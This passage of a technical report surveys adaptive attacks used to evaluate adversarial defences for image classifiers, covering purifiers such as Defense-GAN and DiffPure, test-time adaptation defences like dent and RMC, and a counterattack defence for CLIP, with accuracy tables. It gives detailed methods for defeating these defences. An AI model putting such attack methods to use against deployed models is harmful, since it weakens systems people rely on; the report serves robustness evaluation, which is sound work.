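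Mao and colleagues attacked their own defence in this way. Let L_c be the classification loss and L_s the contrastive loss that the purifier lowers. They reasoned that the purifier can't do much to an image whose contrastive loss is already as low as a clean image's. The attacker should therefore look for an image x′ within the budget that solves

maximise L_c(x′) subject to L_s(x′) ≤ ε′

where ε′ is the value that L_s reaches on natural images. They then replaced the constraint with a penalty and maximised L_c(x′) − λL_s(x′) for several weights λ. A weight of zero gives the ordinary attack on the static model. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one of their classifiers.

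| Weight λ | Static model | With purification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.30% | 64.64% |
| 1 | 65.38% | 66.72% |
| 4 | 70.60% | 70.55% |
| 10 | 74.42% | 73.19% |

At a weight of 4, purification no longer helped, as intended, but the perturbations were also much less effective against the classifier itself. Mao and colleagues called this a "lose-lose situation for the attacker", concluded that the best attack was to ignore the defence, and used a weight of zero for their main results. The 58.4% that Croce and colleagues later measured shows that this conclusion was wrong.

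Two other groups had similar results. Shi and colleagues tried the same kind of penalty with three different purification losses. As the penalty's weight grew, accuracy rose for two losses and stayed level for the third. Hwang and colleagues used this attack against AID-Purifier, with the discriminator's loss as the penalty, and it was no more effective than attacks that left out the purifier.

### Why the penalised attacks were weak

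Shi and colleagues suggest that the added term obscures the gradient of the classification loss. This is plausible, because a step that uses only the signs of the gradient can easily follow the penalty and ignore the classification loss. But the formula has more basic problems.

The attack never runs the defence, so it receives no information about what the purifier does to x′. In the supplement to their paper, Mao and colleagues start from the classification loss of the purified image, x′ + r, but the correction r disappears during the derivation, and the final formula gives the classification loss of the unpurified image.

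The formula is also more restrictive than an attacker needs. A perturbation succeeds if the classifier mislabels the purified image, however much the purifier changed it. But the penalty, which BPDA does not use, steers the attack away from images with a high contrastive loss, even those the classifier would still mislabel after purification.

AID-Purifier would change the image even if the inner loss were very low, because each sign step moves a channel by 2 levels for any nonzero gradient, however small. An image that the discriminator already rates as clean can still change by several levels, which may be enough to restore the correct label.

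The fixed weight also weakens the attack. A constraint has no effect once the image satisfies it, but a penalty keeps using budget that could have gone towards misclassification. Some images may need a large weight and others none. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and keeping the best one for each image. Including an attack with a weight of zero ensures that the combined result is at least as strong as the non-adaptive attack. Mao and colleagues instead compared the average accuracy at each weight.

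Croce and colleagues point to the evaluations by Mao and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues, in which the adaptive attack did less damage than an attack that ignored the defence. That result should have been a warning. Croce and colleagues advise evaluators to make sure that the adaptive attack is the stronger one.

### Searching over latent codes

Merging the levels works better against Defense-GAN, because a perfect search would return any picture G(z) from the generator unchanged. Athalye and colleagues used this property in an attack separate from the BPDA attack. They searched for a code whose picture was close to the test image and fooled the classifier, by minimising

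‖G(z) − x‖² + c · L(G(z))

where L here is low when the classifier is wrong. Each step differentiates through the generator once and needs no inner search. Against a hypothetical defence with a perfect search, the attack always succeeded, and it needed only 46% more distortion than an attack on the undefended classifier. But it failed on the real Defense-GAN because of the errors in its search.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues solved this problem in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised 2019). They began with a more powerful attacker who chooses two latent codes, z and z′. The images generated from these codes must be close together, and the attacker tries to make the classifier's outputs for them differ as much as possible.

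The maximum that this search looks for bounds what any attack can achieve. If the defence rejects images whose reconstruction is more than η away, and the attacker can move an image by at most ε, then the reconstructions of the original and perturbed images are at most 2η + ε apart. The attack can't change the output by more than the largest difference in output over all pairs of pictures within that distance, even if the defence's search returns a poor code. Gradient methods may not find this largest difference, so the value they return is not a guaranteed bound.

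The pictures in such a pair need not resemble any test image, so Jalal and colleagues changed the method to attack Defense-GAN. They fixed the test image x and searched for a single code z whose picture G(z) stayed within the budget. To allow for errors in the defence's search, they added random noise of a fixed length to G(z) and averaged the classification loss over 100 draws, so the classifier had to be wrong for nearby pictures as well.

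They also adjusted the weight on the distance during the attack, raising it while the picture was outside the budget and lowering it once the picture was inside. This avoided the fixed weight that hampered the penalised attacks.

With the search settings that Athalye and colleagues had used, 20,000 steps from each of 20 starts, Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3%, compared with 55% under BPDA. With the original 200 steps from ten starts, the search is less accurate and its results vary more. With these settings, Jalal and colleagues tried six larger noise levels for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%. The budget was about 4.0 in Euclidean length, almost twice what the attack on a perfect search had needed on average. This allowed the attack to move well past the boundary, so the same method might do less well with a tighter budget.

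The method depends on a generator that can produce pictures close to the test images, and on a search that returns those pictures nearly unchanged. A penalty on the code can break the second condition. In the two-pixel model, class A can produce the image (1, 0), but the penalty makes its search return (0.8, 0).

### Choosing an approximation

If every step of a defence has a usable derivative and there is enough memory, the attacker should differentiate the actual steps. On the ten-step denoising purifier described earlier, ordinary backpropagation produced a much stronger attack than using the identity as the purifier's gradient. Small simplifications can still leave the attack equally strong. Croce and colleagues left the purifier's step-size calculation out of the backward pass, and including it did not improve the attack.

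For other defences, the choice depends on what the search changes:

- If it changes weights, activations or controls, and the image also enters the last forward pass, freeze the result of the search and differentiate that pass.
- If it changes the image by sign steps, start with the identity, and average over the intermediate images if the attack stalls.
- If it returns a picture from a generator with a short latent code, search over the codes and add noise to cover the errors of the defence's search.

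Using a shorter copy of the search can make any of these attacks faster. The penalised attack is only worth adding to a set that already contains stronger ones. Since no single attack was best against all nine defences, Croce and colleagues recommend trying several approximations. An evaluator can test each one on about a hundred images, measure the accuracy of the complete defence, and use the remaining computation on the approximation that lowers it most.

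## Attacking long, random purification loops

The identity approximation that broke several short purifiers works badly on purifiers built from diffusion models, which clean an image in dozens of small steps and add random noise as they do so. For DiffPure, the best-known of these, reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from 42% to 86% with the same budget and the same kind of classifier. Most of that variation comes from how the attacker differentiates the loop, which attack uses the gradient, and which predictions the evaluator counts as wrong.

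### From noise to a likelier image

The network D in a diffusion model estimates the clean image behind a copy with Gaussian noise of strength σ. It also shows which changes would make a noisy image more probable:

∇ₓ log p_σ(x) ≈ ( D(x, σ) − x ) / σ²

Here p_σ is the probability density of images with that much noise. The gradient on the left is called the score, and a small step along it makes the image more likely.

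*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds enough noise to the input to mask a small perturbation, runs a diffusion model's denoising process down to zero noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Nie and colleagues proved that the added noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But noise also destroys image content, so robust accuracy first rises and then falls as the noise gets stronger.

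DiffPure is only loosely an optimisation. Each denoising step follows a score, which is gradient ascent on a log-probability, but that log-probability changes from step to step as the noise level falls. The sampler also adds fresh noise at each step and ends at a random plausible image rather than a maximum. The final image therefore satisfies no condition that implicit differentiation could use.

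Purifiers based on an energy function U, which is low for likely images, repeat the update x ← x − (η²/2)∇U(x) + ηz, where z is fresh noise. This is Langevin dynamics, which is closer to an ordinary search because it is gradient descent on a fixed objective with noise added. In both designs the input supplies only the starting point, so the gradient with respect to the input can vanish or explode.

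### Purifiers with an explicit objective

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) made the optimisation explicit. Its defence, ScoreOpt, looks for the most probable clean image x given the attacked image x_adv. By Bayes' rule, this means minimising −log p(x) − log p(x_adv | x). For the first term, ScoreOpt uses the average of ‖D(x + σε, σ) − x‖² over random noise ε, which is small if the denoiser D returns the image almost unchanged.

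The second term keeps the result close to the input. A plain squared distance worked poorly and was sensitive to its weight, so Zhang and colleagues instead compare the denoised versions of the two images. Each step draws a random noise level and moves the image down the gradient, and about five steps were enough.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, replaced the generic distance with a learned model of adversarial perturbations. Their defence, AAOpt, minimises

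−log p(x) − λ log p_pert(x − x_adv)

where p_pert is high for differences that look like the perturbations in its training data. Purification had appealed to developers partly because it required no assumptions about the attack. AAOpt gives up some of that advantage, as Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge in their later paper on TARO, because its perturbation model depends on the attacks used to train it.

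### Averaging over the noise

Because the attacker can't know which noise values a random purifier will draw, expectation over transformation (EoT) looks for a perturbation that raises the average loss:

∇ₓ E[ L(F(x; ω), y) ] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ L(F(x; ω_i), y)

F is the complete defence and ω stands for all the random numbers in one run. Each of the n terms needs a full run of the purifier and a full backward pass, and the error of the average shrinks only as 1/√n.

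Suppose the gradient for one colour channel averages 1 and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation is roughly normal, a single run gives the correct sign 58% of the time, averaging 20 runs gives it 81% of the time, and averaging 200 runs gives it 99.8% of the time. An attacker can also take more steps with fewer runs each, because wrong signs tend to cancel over many small steps.

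The ten-step denoising purifier discussed earlier, which Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2021, was the first diffusion-style purifier to clearly fail under such an attack. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, eight times the attacker's budget per channel, repeats the process ten times and averages the class probabilities. Croce and colleagues ran only ten steps of APGD but averaged 200 gradients at each step. The purifier's accuracy fell from 69.71% under BPDA to 33.7% under ordinary backpropagation.

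Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked the same defence with 200 steps of PGD and 20 gradients per step, and measured 33.48% accuracy. The two attacks used 2,000 and 4,000 gradients per image and reached almost the same accuracy, so the result does not seem to depend much on how the attacker divides the draws. The static model had 0% accuracy under attack, so the purifier did help, but by about half as much as its developers had reported.

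Attacks on simpler random defences may need far fewer draws. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that view web-shop pages. One simple defence, which adds noise to the page image, kept 39.6% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about it. An attack that averaged over two noise draws per step reduced this to 12.1%, measured on fresh draws. The test covered 60 pages, so both figures are uncertain by several percentage points.

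### Exact gradients through a long sampler

Ordinary backpropagation through dozens of denoising steps can take more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which recovers the earlier states by solving the sampler's equation backwards from the purified image.

The backward path would retrace the forward one if the solvers were exact, but with finite steps it drifts away. Suppose each forward step shrinks the image's distance from some clean picture by a tenth. A simple backward solver with the same step size enlarges the distance by a tenth, so a forward step and its reversal multiply the distance by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 instead of 1. After 100 steps, the recovered distance is only 37% of the true one. The method therefore evaluates the denoiser's derivatives at images that the purifier never produced.

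The neural-ODE defence on the RobustBench leaderboard shows the effect without any randomness. Its reported robust accuracy of 57.76% came from AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim backpropagated through the solver's actual steps and measured 49.28%, below the 53.69% of the classifier without the ODE layer.

Checkpointing avoids the adjoint method's error. For a random purifier, it has to store the noise draws as well as the intermediate images, because recomputing a step with new noise would not reproduce the original run. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) used this approach and obtained gradients that matched those from ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

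Ordinary backpropagation through an energy-based purifier ran out of memory after 150 purification steps, and the defence uses 1,500. An attack with 100 steps and 20 random runs per step therefore computes 3 million purification steps for each image, not counting the recomputation.

If exact gradients take too long to compute, the attacker can differentiate a shorter purifier. Lee and Kim remove the same total amount of noise in fewer denoising steps and backpropagate through all of them. They could fit 20 steps on a 40 GB graphics card. Using more steps usually made the attack slightly stronger, but sometimes made it weaker when the noise was heavy.

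Some defences also repeat the entire cycle of adding and removing noise. Attacking through the same number of cycles as the defence uses worked best against defences with one or two cycles. Against defences with three and five cycles, attacks through two and three cycles did more damage. An evaluator should therefore try the matching number and a few smaller ones, and always measure accuracy on the full defence.

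Attacks on purifiers with an explicit objective can contain another error that is easy to miss. Each purification step uses a gradient of the objective, so the attacker needs second derivatives. By default, PyTorch, which most of these projects use, returns the inner gradient without recording how it depends on the current image. The second derivatives are then lost and each step's derivative becomes the identity, so the attacker unknowingly runs BPDA on a defence that could be differentiated exactly.

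Wesego and Rooshenas found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a 2025 purifier that works in the feature space of the image-and-text model CLIP. The reported robust accuracies of two versions on CIFAR-10 were 91.1% and 88.0%. With the missing derivatives restored, AutoAttack reduced both to 0.0%. Averaging over more random samples would not have revealed the problem, because the derivatives were missing from every sample.

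Even a correctly recorded second derivative can be useless. If a network uses piecewise linear activations, the gradient of its energy is piecewise constant and the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. This is probably why Du and colleagues trained a version of the energy-based purifier with smooth activations. The smooth version's accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients. The original network's accuracy was 53.5% under BPDA. The 6.08% is strong evidence against the original's robustness too, although it was measured on the smooth version.

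### When a random prediction counts as wrong

A random defence can classify the same attacked image differently from run to run, so its robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator combines the runs. Suppose that, after an attack on 100 images, the purifier is correct in 95% of runs for 40 of them, in 60% of runs for another 30, and in 10% of runs for the other 30.

| Rule for counting an image as robust | Robust accuracy |
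|---|---|
| Correct in one fresh run | 59% |
| Correct by majority vote over very many runs | 70% |
| Correct in all of ten runs | 24% |

All three rows use the same defence and the same perturbations. The strict rule suits a system where an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and one mistake is enough to cause harm. The majority vote suits a system that purifies each image many times and combines the results. A single run suits a system that purifies each image once, but the figure is noisy on a small test set.

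Attack software can accidentally give the defence many chances to fail if it checks one random run after each attack step and records a success at the first error. Even an unperturbed image that the purifier labels correctly in 95% of runs has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 such checks. The evaluator can avoid this by saving the final image and testing it on fresh runs.

Du and colleagues retested DiffAttack, a 2023 attack on diffusion purifiers that had reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. On fresh runs, DiffPure classified 55.49% of DiffAttack's images correctly with one run each, and 61.57% when they averaged 50 runs. For their own attack, averaging lowered accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75%. Averaging makes the usual result for each image, right or wrong, occur almost every time. It therefore favours the defence when the attack has left many images only occasionally misclassified.

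Du and colleagues also repeated one attack three times on the same 60 images. The three accuracies were 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one run per image, and 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33% with 50 runs. Retesting the saved images is much faster than attacking them. For the energy-based purifier, it took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for the standard evaluation.

### DiffPure under successive attacks

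Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure, more than five points above the best adversarially trained model of the same size without extra data. The table shows how later tests changed the gradient and the attack. All used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and averaged 20 random runs per attack step. The figures from 2026 average 50 runs for each prediction.

| Year | Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Robust accuracy |
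|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| 2023 | Adjoint method | PGD | 74.38% |
| 2023 | Shorter purifier | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| 2023 | Shorter purifier | PGD | 46.84% |
| 2026 | Identity (BPDA) | PGD | 86.08% |
| 2026 | Exact, with checkpointing | APGD | 42.75% |

The three rows for 2023 come from Lee and Kim. The strongest of these attacks needed both PGD and a better gradient than the adjoint one. With PGD, replacing the adjoint gradient lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. With the better gradient, switching from AutoAttack to PGD lowered it by 16.8 points.

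AutoAttack's weakness here is more likely to come from how it chooses which images to return than from its automatic step sizes. It is designed for deterministic models, so it may keep a perturbation that succeeded in one run by chance, and it returns the clean image when it finds nothing. Both behaviours raise accuracy when the evaluator tests the saved images on fresh noise. Du and colleagues used APGD, which sets its steps in the same way, but saved the image with the highest loss. Accuracy was 42.75%, close to the 41.76% under plain PGD, so the step sizes are probably not the cause.

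The identity approximation does worst, probably because, as on Defense-GAN, the attack can use most of its budget on changes that the purifier removes. For DiffPure, these are changes to fine detail.

*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. It keeps the exact classification gradient, backpropagating through the sampler in segments to save memory, and adds a second loss that rewards disturbing the reconstruction. The weight on that loss needs careful tuning, because too little leaves the vanishing gradient in place and too much diverts the attack from the classifier's decision boundary. Du and colleagues attribute the attack's weakness in their comparison to the added loss.

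*ADBM* (2024) criticises the shorter purifier too, because it does not give the full gradient, and stresses that attacks on a random defence need enough steps and enough samples. On CIFAR-10, the full gradient made only a modest difference to accuracy (46.84% versus 42.75%). With about 500 images, each figure has a standard error of roughly two points, so the gap could be partly chance.

The later attack made more difference on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported 40.93% robust accuracy for DiffPure, Lee and Kim measured 38.71%, and Du and colleagues measured 22%. Du and colleagues' attack took 50 steps, compared with 20 for Lee and Kim's, so the exact gradient may not explain the whole drop. They also tested only 100 images.

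In 2025, Kassis and colleagues proposed another attack, DiffBreak, which changes the threat model by limiting changes with a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a maximum change per pixel. It produces smooth, low-frequency changes that a denoiser is unlikely to remove. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran it on a version of DiffPure, using 64 images in each of three trials, accuracy fell to 0.0%. This result reveals a weakness to changes that the usual per-pixel limit may exclude, but it is not directly comparable with the 42.75%.

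Weak attacks can also mislead developers about their own design choices. Lee and Kim tested a purifier that uses guidance, an extra term that pulls the denoised image back towards the input. Under BPDA, accuracy was about 75% without guidance and with each of two kinds of guidance. When the attack instead used gradients through a shorter purifier, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance based on squared error, and 6.88% with guidance based on structural similarity. Guidance had raised accuracy on clean images, from 87.70% to 93.75% for the structural similarity version, so under BPDA it appeared to improve clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

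### The case for purification

DiffPure still gives substantial protection, at 42%, to a classifier that has no robustness of its own. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that this protection comes from randomness. The purifier's random path avoids the most effective attack direction, whereas adversarial training makes the loss change slowly around an image. The paper proposes strengthening the purifier by training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations.

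Nie and colleagues report similar evidence. When they replaced DiffPure's random sampler with a deterministic one, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. But they used the original attack, and attacks with exact gradients have since reduced the random version's accuracy to about the same level. Evaluators would have to attack both samplers with exact gradients to find out how much of the 31-point gap is robustness.

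Another argument for purification is that it may resist attacks the developer did not foresee. When Nie and colleagues tested attacks that slightly warp the image, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, while a model trained against small changes to every pixel kept 4.8%. This is a real weakness of adversarial training, but the DiffPure figure needs the same correction as its other early results because it also predates the stronger attacks.

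Lee and Kim used their own attack to design a better purifier. It adds and removes noise eight times, gently at first and then more strongly, and averages ten runs. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 55.82%, nine points higher than DiffPure's but ten points lower than that of an adversarially trained model of the same size. They reported the worst result from attacks using several shorter purifiers, a reasonable precaution, but they did not have exact gradients for the full process.

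The highest reported accuracies now come from purifiers with an explicit objective. ScoreOpt's developers measured 90.59% under BPDA and 67.68% under PGD with an approximate gradient, taken through a single denoising step. Zhang and colleagues checked this approximation against exact gradients and found that the attack succeeded on 51.0% of images with either one. They ran the check on a version of the defence that takes one optimisation step, so it is weak evidence about longer searches, in which the second derivatives multiply.

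Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO, the purifier that combines several noise levels, more completely. They first attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, using a one-step approximation to the purifier's gradient, and then ran AutoAttack on 128 images with gradients computed through the entire loop. TARO-2 uses two noise levels, and TARO-2-AA adds AAOpt's perturbation model.

| Purifier | PGD, approximate gradient | AutoAttack, gradient through the whole loop |
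|---|---|---|
| ScoreOpt | 64.96% | 74.22% |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 87.50% |

TARO-2 lost 17 points under the second attack, which is about four standard errors. Most of its lead over ScoreOpt in the first column therefore came from the approximate gradient. ScoreOpt did better under the second attack than under the first, so AutoAttack was again the weaker attack for at least one random purifier. A test with exact gradients, 20 random runs per step and 200 steps of PGD would give stronger evidence. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) used this configuration for its purifier, citing evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences.

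The accuracy of the two purifiers with a perturbation model barely changed between the columns. Either they are much more robust than any earlier defence, or both attacks overestimate their robustness. Their accuracy of more than 85% is well above the 73.71% of the best model on RobustBench, although the classifier behind them had no adversarial training. TARO-2-AA also kept 90.10% accuracy under DiffBreak, close to its accuracy on clean images, even though DiffBreak does not limit the change to each pixel.

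Before accepting these figures, readers should check whether the attack code kept the defence's instruction to treat its networks' outputs as constants during each update. The basic TARO has the same instruction, but in TARO-2-AA it makes the loss linear in the image. If an attacker leaves it in place, the derivative of every update is exactly the identity, and backpropagating through the whole loop gives the same gradient as BPDA. Wesego and Rooshenas removed the instruction in a separate test, and accuracy fell by only about one point, to 85.86%. But that test used the 20-step PGD attack, so it does not show how the defence would fare against a longer attack with every derivative in place.

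## Attacking defences that adapt the model, its prompts or a whole batch

Purifiers change only the image, but other defences adapt the classifier to the images it receives, so the model that makes the prediction doesn't exist until the attacker has submitted the perturbation. An attacker can still run the adaptation on a private copy and look for perturbations that fool the adapted models. Such attacks have removed most of the reported gains of dent and several similar defences. Most published tests of newer defences for models trained on images and text use attacks that aren't designed to account for the defence.

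### Dent and confident mistakes

Dent, the defence with the "stale" gradient described earlier, adapts a model to lower the entropy of its predictions:

H = − Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The standard version makes one update for a whole batch of 128 images and takes 30 steps. The second version, which adapts to each image separately, takes six steps and adds a term that rewards spreading the predictions in a batch over many classes. It produced the gains of more than 20 points against AutoAttack that Wang and colleagues reported. Both versions return to the original weights after each batch.

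In a model with two classes, lowering the entropy by adjusting the scores directly makes a wrong prediction more confident. If s is the score for the first class minus the score for the second, and p is the first class's probability, the derivative of the entropy with respect to s is −s·p(1 − p). Gradient descent on s therefore moves s further from zero, and small steps never change the predicted label. Dent adjusts s only indirectly, through the normalisation layers, so it can change the label, most likely when s is close to zero.

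An attack that stops just past the decision boundary leaves s close to zero. This may explain a result that Wang and colleagues presented as evidence for dent. They computed perturbations with a budget of 1.5/255 against an ordinary model, which reduced its accuracy to 11.6%. Dent's accuracy on the same perturbed images was 82.5%.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, looked for confident mistakes. They ran 100-step PGD on each image 14 times, five times from random starts and once targeting each of the nine wrong classes. They then kept the result with the highest wrong-class probability under the static model.

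They tested the second version of dent on seven adversarially trained models, with 1,000 images and a budget of 8/255. Without dent, one of the models had 57.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. With dent, its accuracy was 80.1% when AutoAttack attacked the complete defence, 61.7% under the perturbations AutoAttack had found for the model without dent, and 58.4% under the confident mistakes. Across the seven models, accuracy with dent under the strongest attack ranged from 0.6 points below to 2.4 points above accuracy without it. With 1,000 images, differences this small could be due to chance.

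AutoAttack did less damage when it ran dent at every step than when it ignored dent, which is a reason to suspect that the attack's gradients were unreliable. Dent's six steps are differentiable, so an attacker could also unroll them, but the confident mistakes had already removed almost all of dent's gain in robustness.

### Learning from the test set

Dent is a mild case of transduction, in which a defence learns from the unlabelled test inputs before it labels them. Chen, Wu and colleagues describe the contest as a game. The attacker receives a labelled test set, perturbs every image within the budget, and submits the images without their labels. The defence trains or adapts a model on them, and a referee measures that model's accuracy on the same images. The attacker's problem is

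maximise L_a(F*, U′) over U′, where F* minimises L_d(F; D, U′)

Here U′ is the perturbed test set, D is the training data, L_a is the attacker's loss, and L_d is the loss that the defence minimises. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another. It has the same form used throughout this report, with an entire model in place of the latent code.

Unrolling is impractical if the inner optimisation trains a network for 100 epochs. Chen, Wu and colleagues also rule out BPDA, because they consider these learners much more complex than the purifiers that BPDA had broken. The remaining option is to freeze a trained model and attack it. The simplest version does this once. A fixed-point attack does it repeatedly, letting the defence train a new model on each result before attacking again.

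The weakness of the fixed-point attack is that each perturbation targets the previous model, while the defence answers with a new one. Suppose the attacker can choose among perturbations a, b and c, and the defence makes a mistake whenever the attacker's loss exceeds 3:

| | Loss on a | Loss on b | Loss on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on a | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Model trained on b | 10 | 0 | 6 |

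Against the model trained on perturbation a, the attacker's best choice is perturbation b. The defence then trains on b, and the best choice becomes a. The attack alternates between the two and fails every time. If the attacker instead keeps both models and maximises the average loss across them, it chooses perturbation c, which has an average loss of 6, compared with 5 for a and 5 for b. Perturbation c will succeed if the model trained on c resembles the other two models.

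Chen, Wu and colleagues turned this idea into the greedy model space attack:

1. Start a collection that contains only the static model.
2. Use PGD to find perturbations that raise the average loss over the collection, or the smallest loss in it.
3. Run the defence on the perturbed images and add the new model to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the perturbations that did most damage to the model trained on them.

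The attack uses the fixed-latent gradient for several adapted models at once, without differentiating through the training. It relies on the fact that adversarial examples tend to transfer between similar models. Over ten rounds, the averaging version computes 55 model gradients for each PGD step taken per round, compared with ten for the fixed-point attack.

### Results on five defences

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column uses the more damaging of the two versions of the greedy attack.

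| Defence | Static model, AutoAttack | Defence, AutoAttack perturbations from a static model | Defence, fixed-point attack | Defence, greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary training | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarial training | 44.3% | 77.9% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| Dent, one of seven models | 57.3% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| DANN | 0.0% | 66.6% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining | 45.3% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

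RMC, short for runtime masking and cleansing, keeps a pool of labelled clean and adversarial training images. For each test image, it finds the 1,024 nearest images in the pool and trains on them before predicting. With an ordinary model, its accuracy on AutoAttack's images was higher than its 93.1% on clean ones. This may be because perturbations computed on the static model lead the search to adversarial training images from the same true class, which are stored with their correct labels. An attack that accounted for the retraining removed this advantage, and with an adversarially trained model RMC did worse than no defence.

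DANN, a domain-adversarial neural network, trains from scratch on labelled training images and the unlabelled test set, learning features that don't reveal which set an image came from. Chen, Wu and colleagues adapted it from other research for use as a defence. It provides the main evidence for attacking a collection of models. The fixed-point attack, which targets one model at a time, left 54.0% accuracy, while the greedy attack, which targets a collection, left 5.5%. On handwritten digits, the figures were 96.8% and 6.2%. Attacking one model at a time was enough against RMC and dent.

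The fifth defence, URejectron, trains a second network to distinguish the training data from the test set and refuses to label images that look unlike the training data. It has a theoretical guarantee for simple classes of model. Chen, Wu and colleagues tested it with a deep network on traffic signs, where half the test images were adversarial. It worked as intended against PGD, but a different attack produced smaller perturbations that URejectron accepted and the classifier mislabelled. Slightly brightening harmless images also made URejectron reject them.

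### Control of the batch and the last move

In dent's second version, the images in a batch affect one another through the term that rewards varied predictions. An attacker can exploit this by choosing which images go together. Chen, Wu and colleagues collected up to 256 adversarial images, sorted them by true class, and submitted them in that order. Dent's accuracy fell below the static model's in all seven cases, by 2.5 to 7.7 points.

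The likely reason is that a sorted batch of 128 images contains only about half of the ten classes. If the model labels five equally common classes correctly, the entropy of its average prediction is ln 5 = 1.61. Spreading the predictions over all ten classes would raise it to ln 10 = 2.30, so the defence's objective favours getting some labels wrong. Sorting reduced accuracy even when the perturbations were not improved. For one model, dent's accuracy against AutoAttack perturbations from the static model was 64.4% in the natural order and 58.0% in the sorted order, the latter exactly matching the static model's accuracy.

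This attack requires control over the whole stream of images. Wang and colleagues assumed a fixed test set, which rules the attack out. They also tested one adversarial image among 15 clean ones, and dent still improved on the static model within ten steps. But they didn't design the perturbations to keep working after the update. An evaluation with one attacked image per batch should use a perturbation designed to work with many different sets of other images, just as EoT averages over random noise. The same applies to the purifier of Mao and colleagues, which compares images within a batch.

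Some defences, such as RMC, also carry information from one input to the next. RMC continues from the model it adapted to the previous image, so the order of earlier images matters. Dent starts again from the original weights for each batch, so an attacker can treat batches separately. RMC's developers had tested an attack on the model from the previous round. That attack assumes the attacker can see the updated weights, but it ignores the next update. Chen, Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded even though they assumed the attacker couldn't see those weights, which favours the defence.

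A defence that adapts after the attack arrives is better protected if it also draws secret random numbers at that point. Adversarial retraining, the last defence in the table, trains a new model from scratch with fresh random numbers for each test set. The attacker trained ten such models and attacked them together, but the perturbations transferred only partly to an eleventh. Its accuracy was 54.1%, nearly nine points higher than an adversarially trained static model's.

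The comparison is uneven because the attacker knew the static model's weights but not the retrained model's. Some of the nine-point difference would probably remain if a developer trained one model and kept its weights secret. Retraining produces new secret weights for each test set, but requires a full adversarial training run each time. An attacker could also train more than ten models, so 54.1% is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

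### A counterattack for CLIP

CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's embedding with those of prompts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest prompt. Test-time defences are attractive because retraining such a large model on adversarial images takes a lot of computation and can make it less accurate on other kinds of image.

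Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed test-time counterattacks (TTC). The defence adds its own perturbation δ to move the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ with every channel of δ at most 4/255

where f is CLIP's image encoder. TTC takes two steps against attacks with a budget of 1/255 and five against a budget of 4/255. It then averages the perturbations from all steps, including the random start, with most weight on the last. With two steps, the weights are about 2%, 12% and 87%.

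To avoid counterattacking clean images, TTC first adds random noise to each image and measures how far its embedding moves. Xing and colleagues found that the embeddings of adversarial images moved less than those of clean ones, which they call "false stability". If the embedding moves by at least 20% of its length, TTC keeps the random noise and skips the counterattack.

The evaluation of TTC used ten steps of PGD on CLIP alone. The attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. TTC raised average accuracy across 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% at a budget of 1/255, and from 0.1% to 20.6% at 4/255.

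The noise test is an obvious target for an informed attacker, because the counterattack never starts if an adversarial image moves as much as a clean one when TTC adds noise. With random noise alone, accuracy was only 3.9% at the smaller budget and 0.1% at the larger.

The counterattack is also not hard to attack. Its search takes two to five steps, so an attacker can unroll it, although this needs second derivatives of the encoder. If the steps take signs, a natural first approximation is to treat the sign function as the identity when computing gradients. Because the search starts at random, the attacker needs to average over several runs. Xing and colleagues describe a similar attack in an appendix, using one counterattack step to approximate the full search, but they report no results for it.

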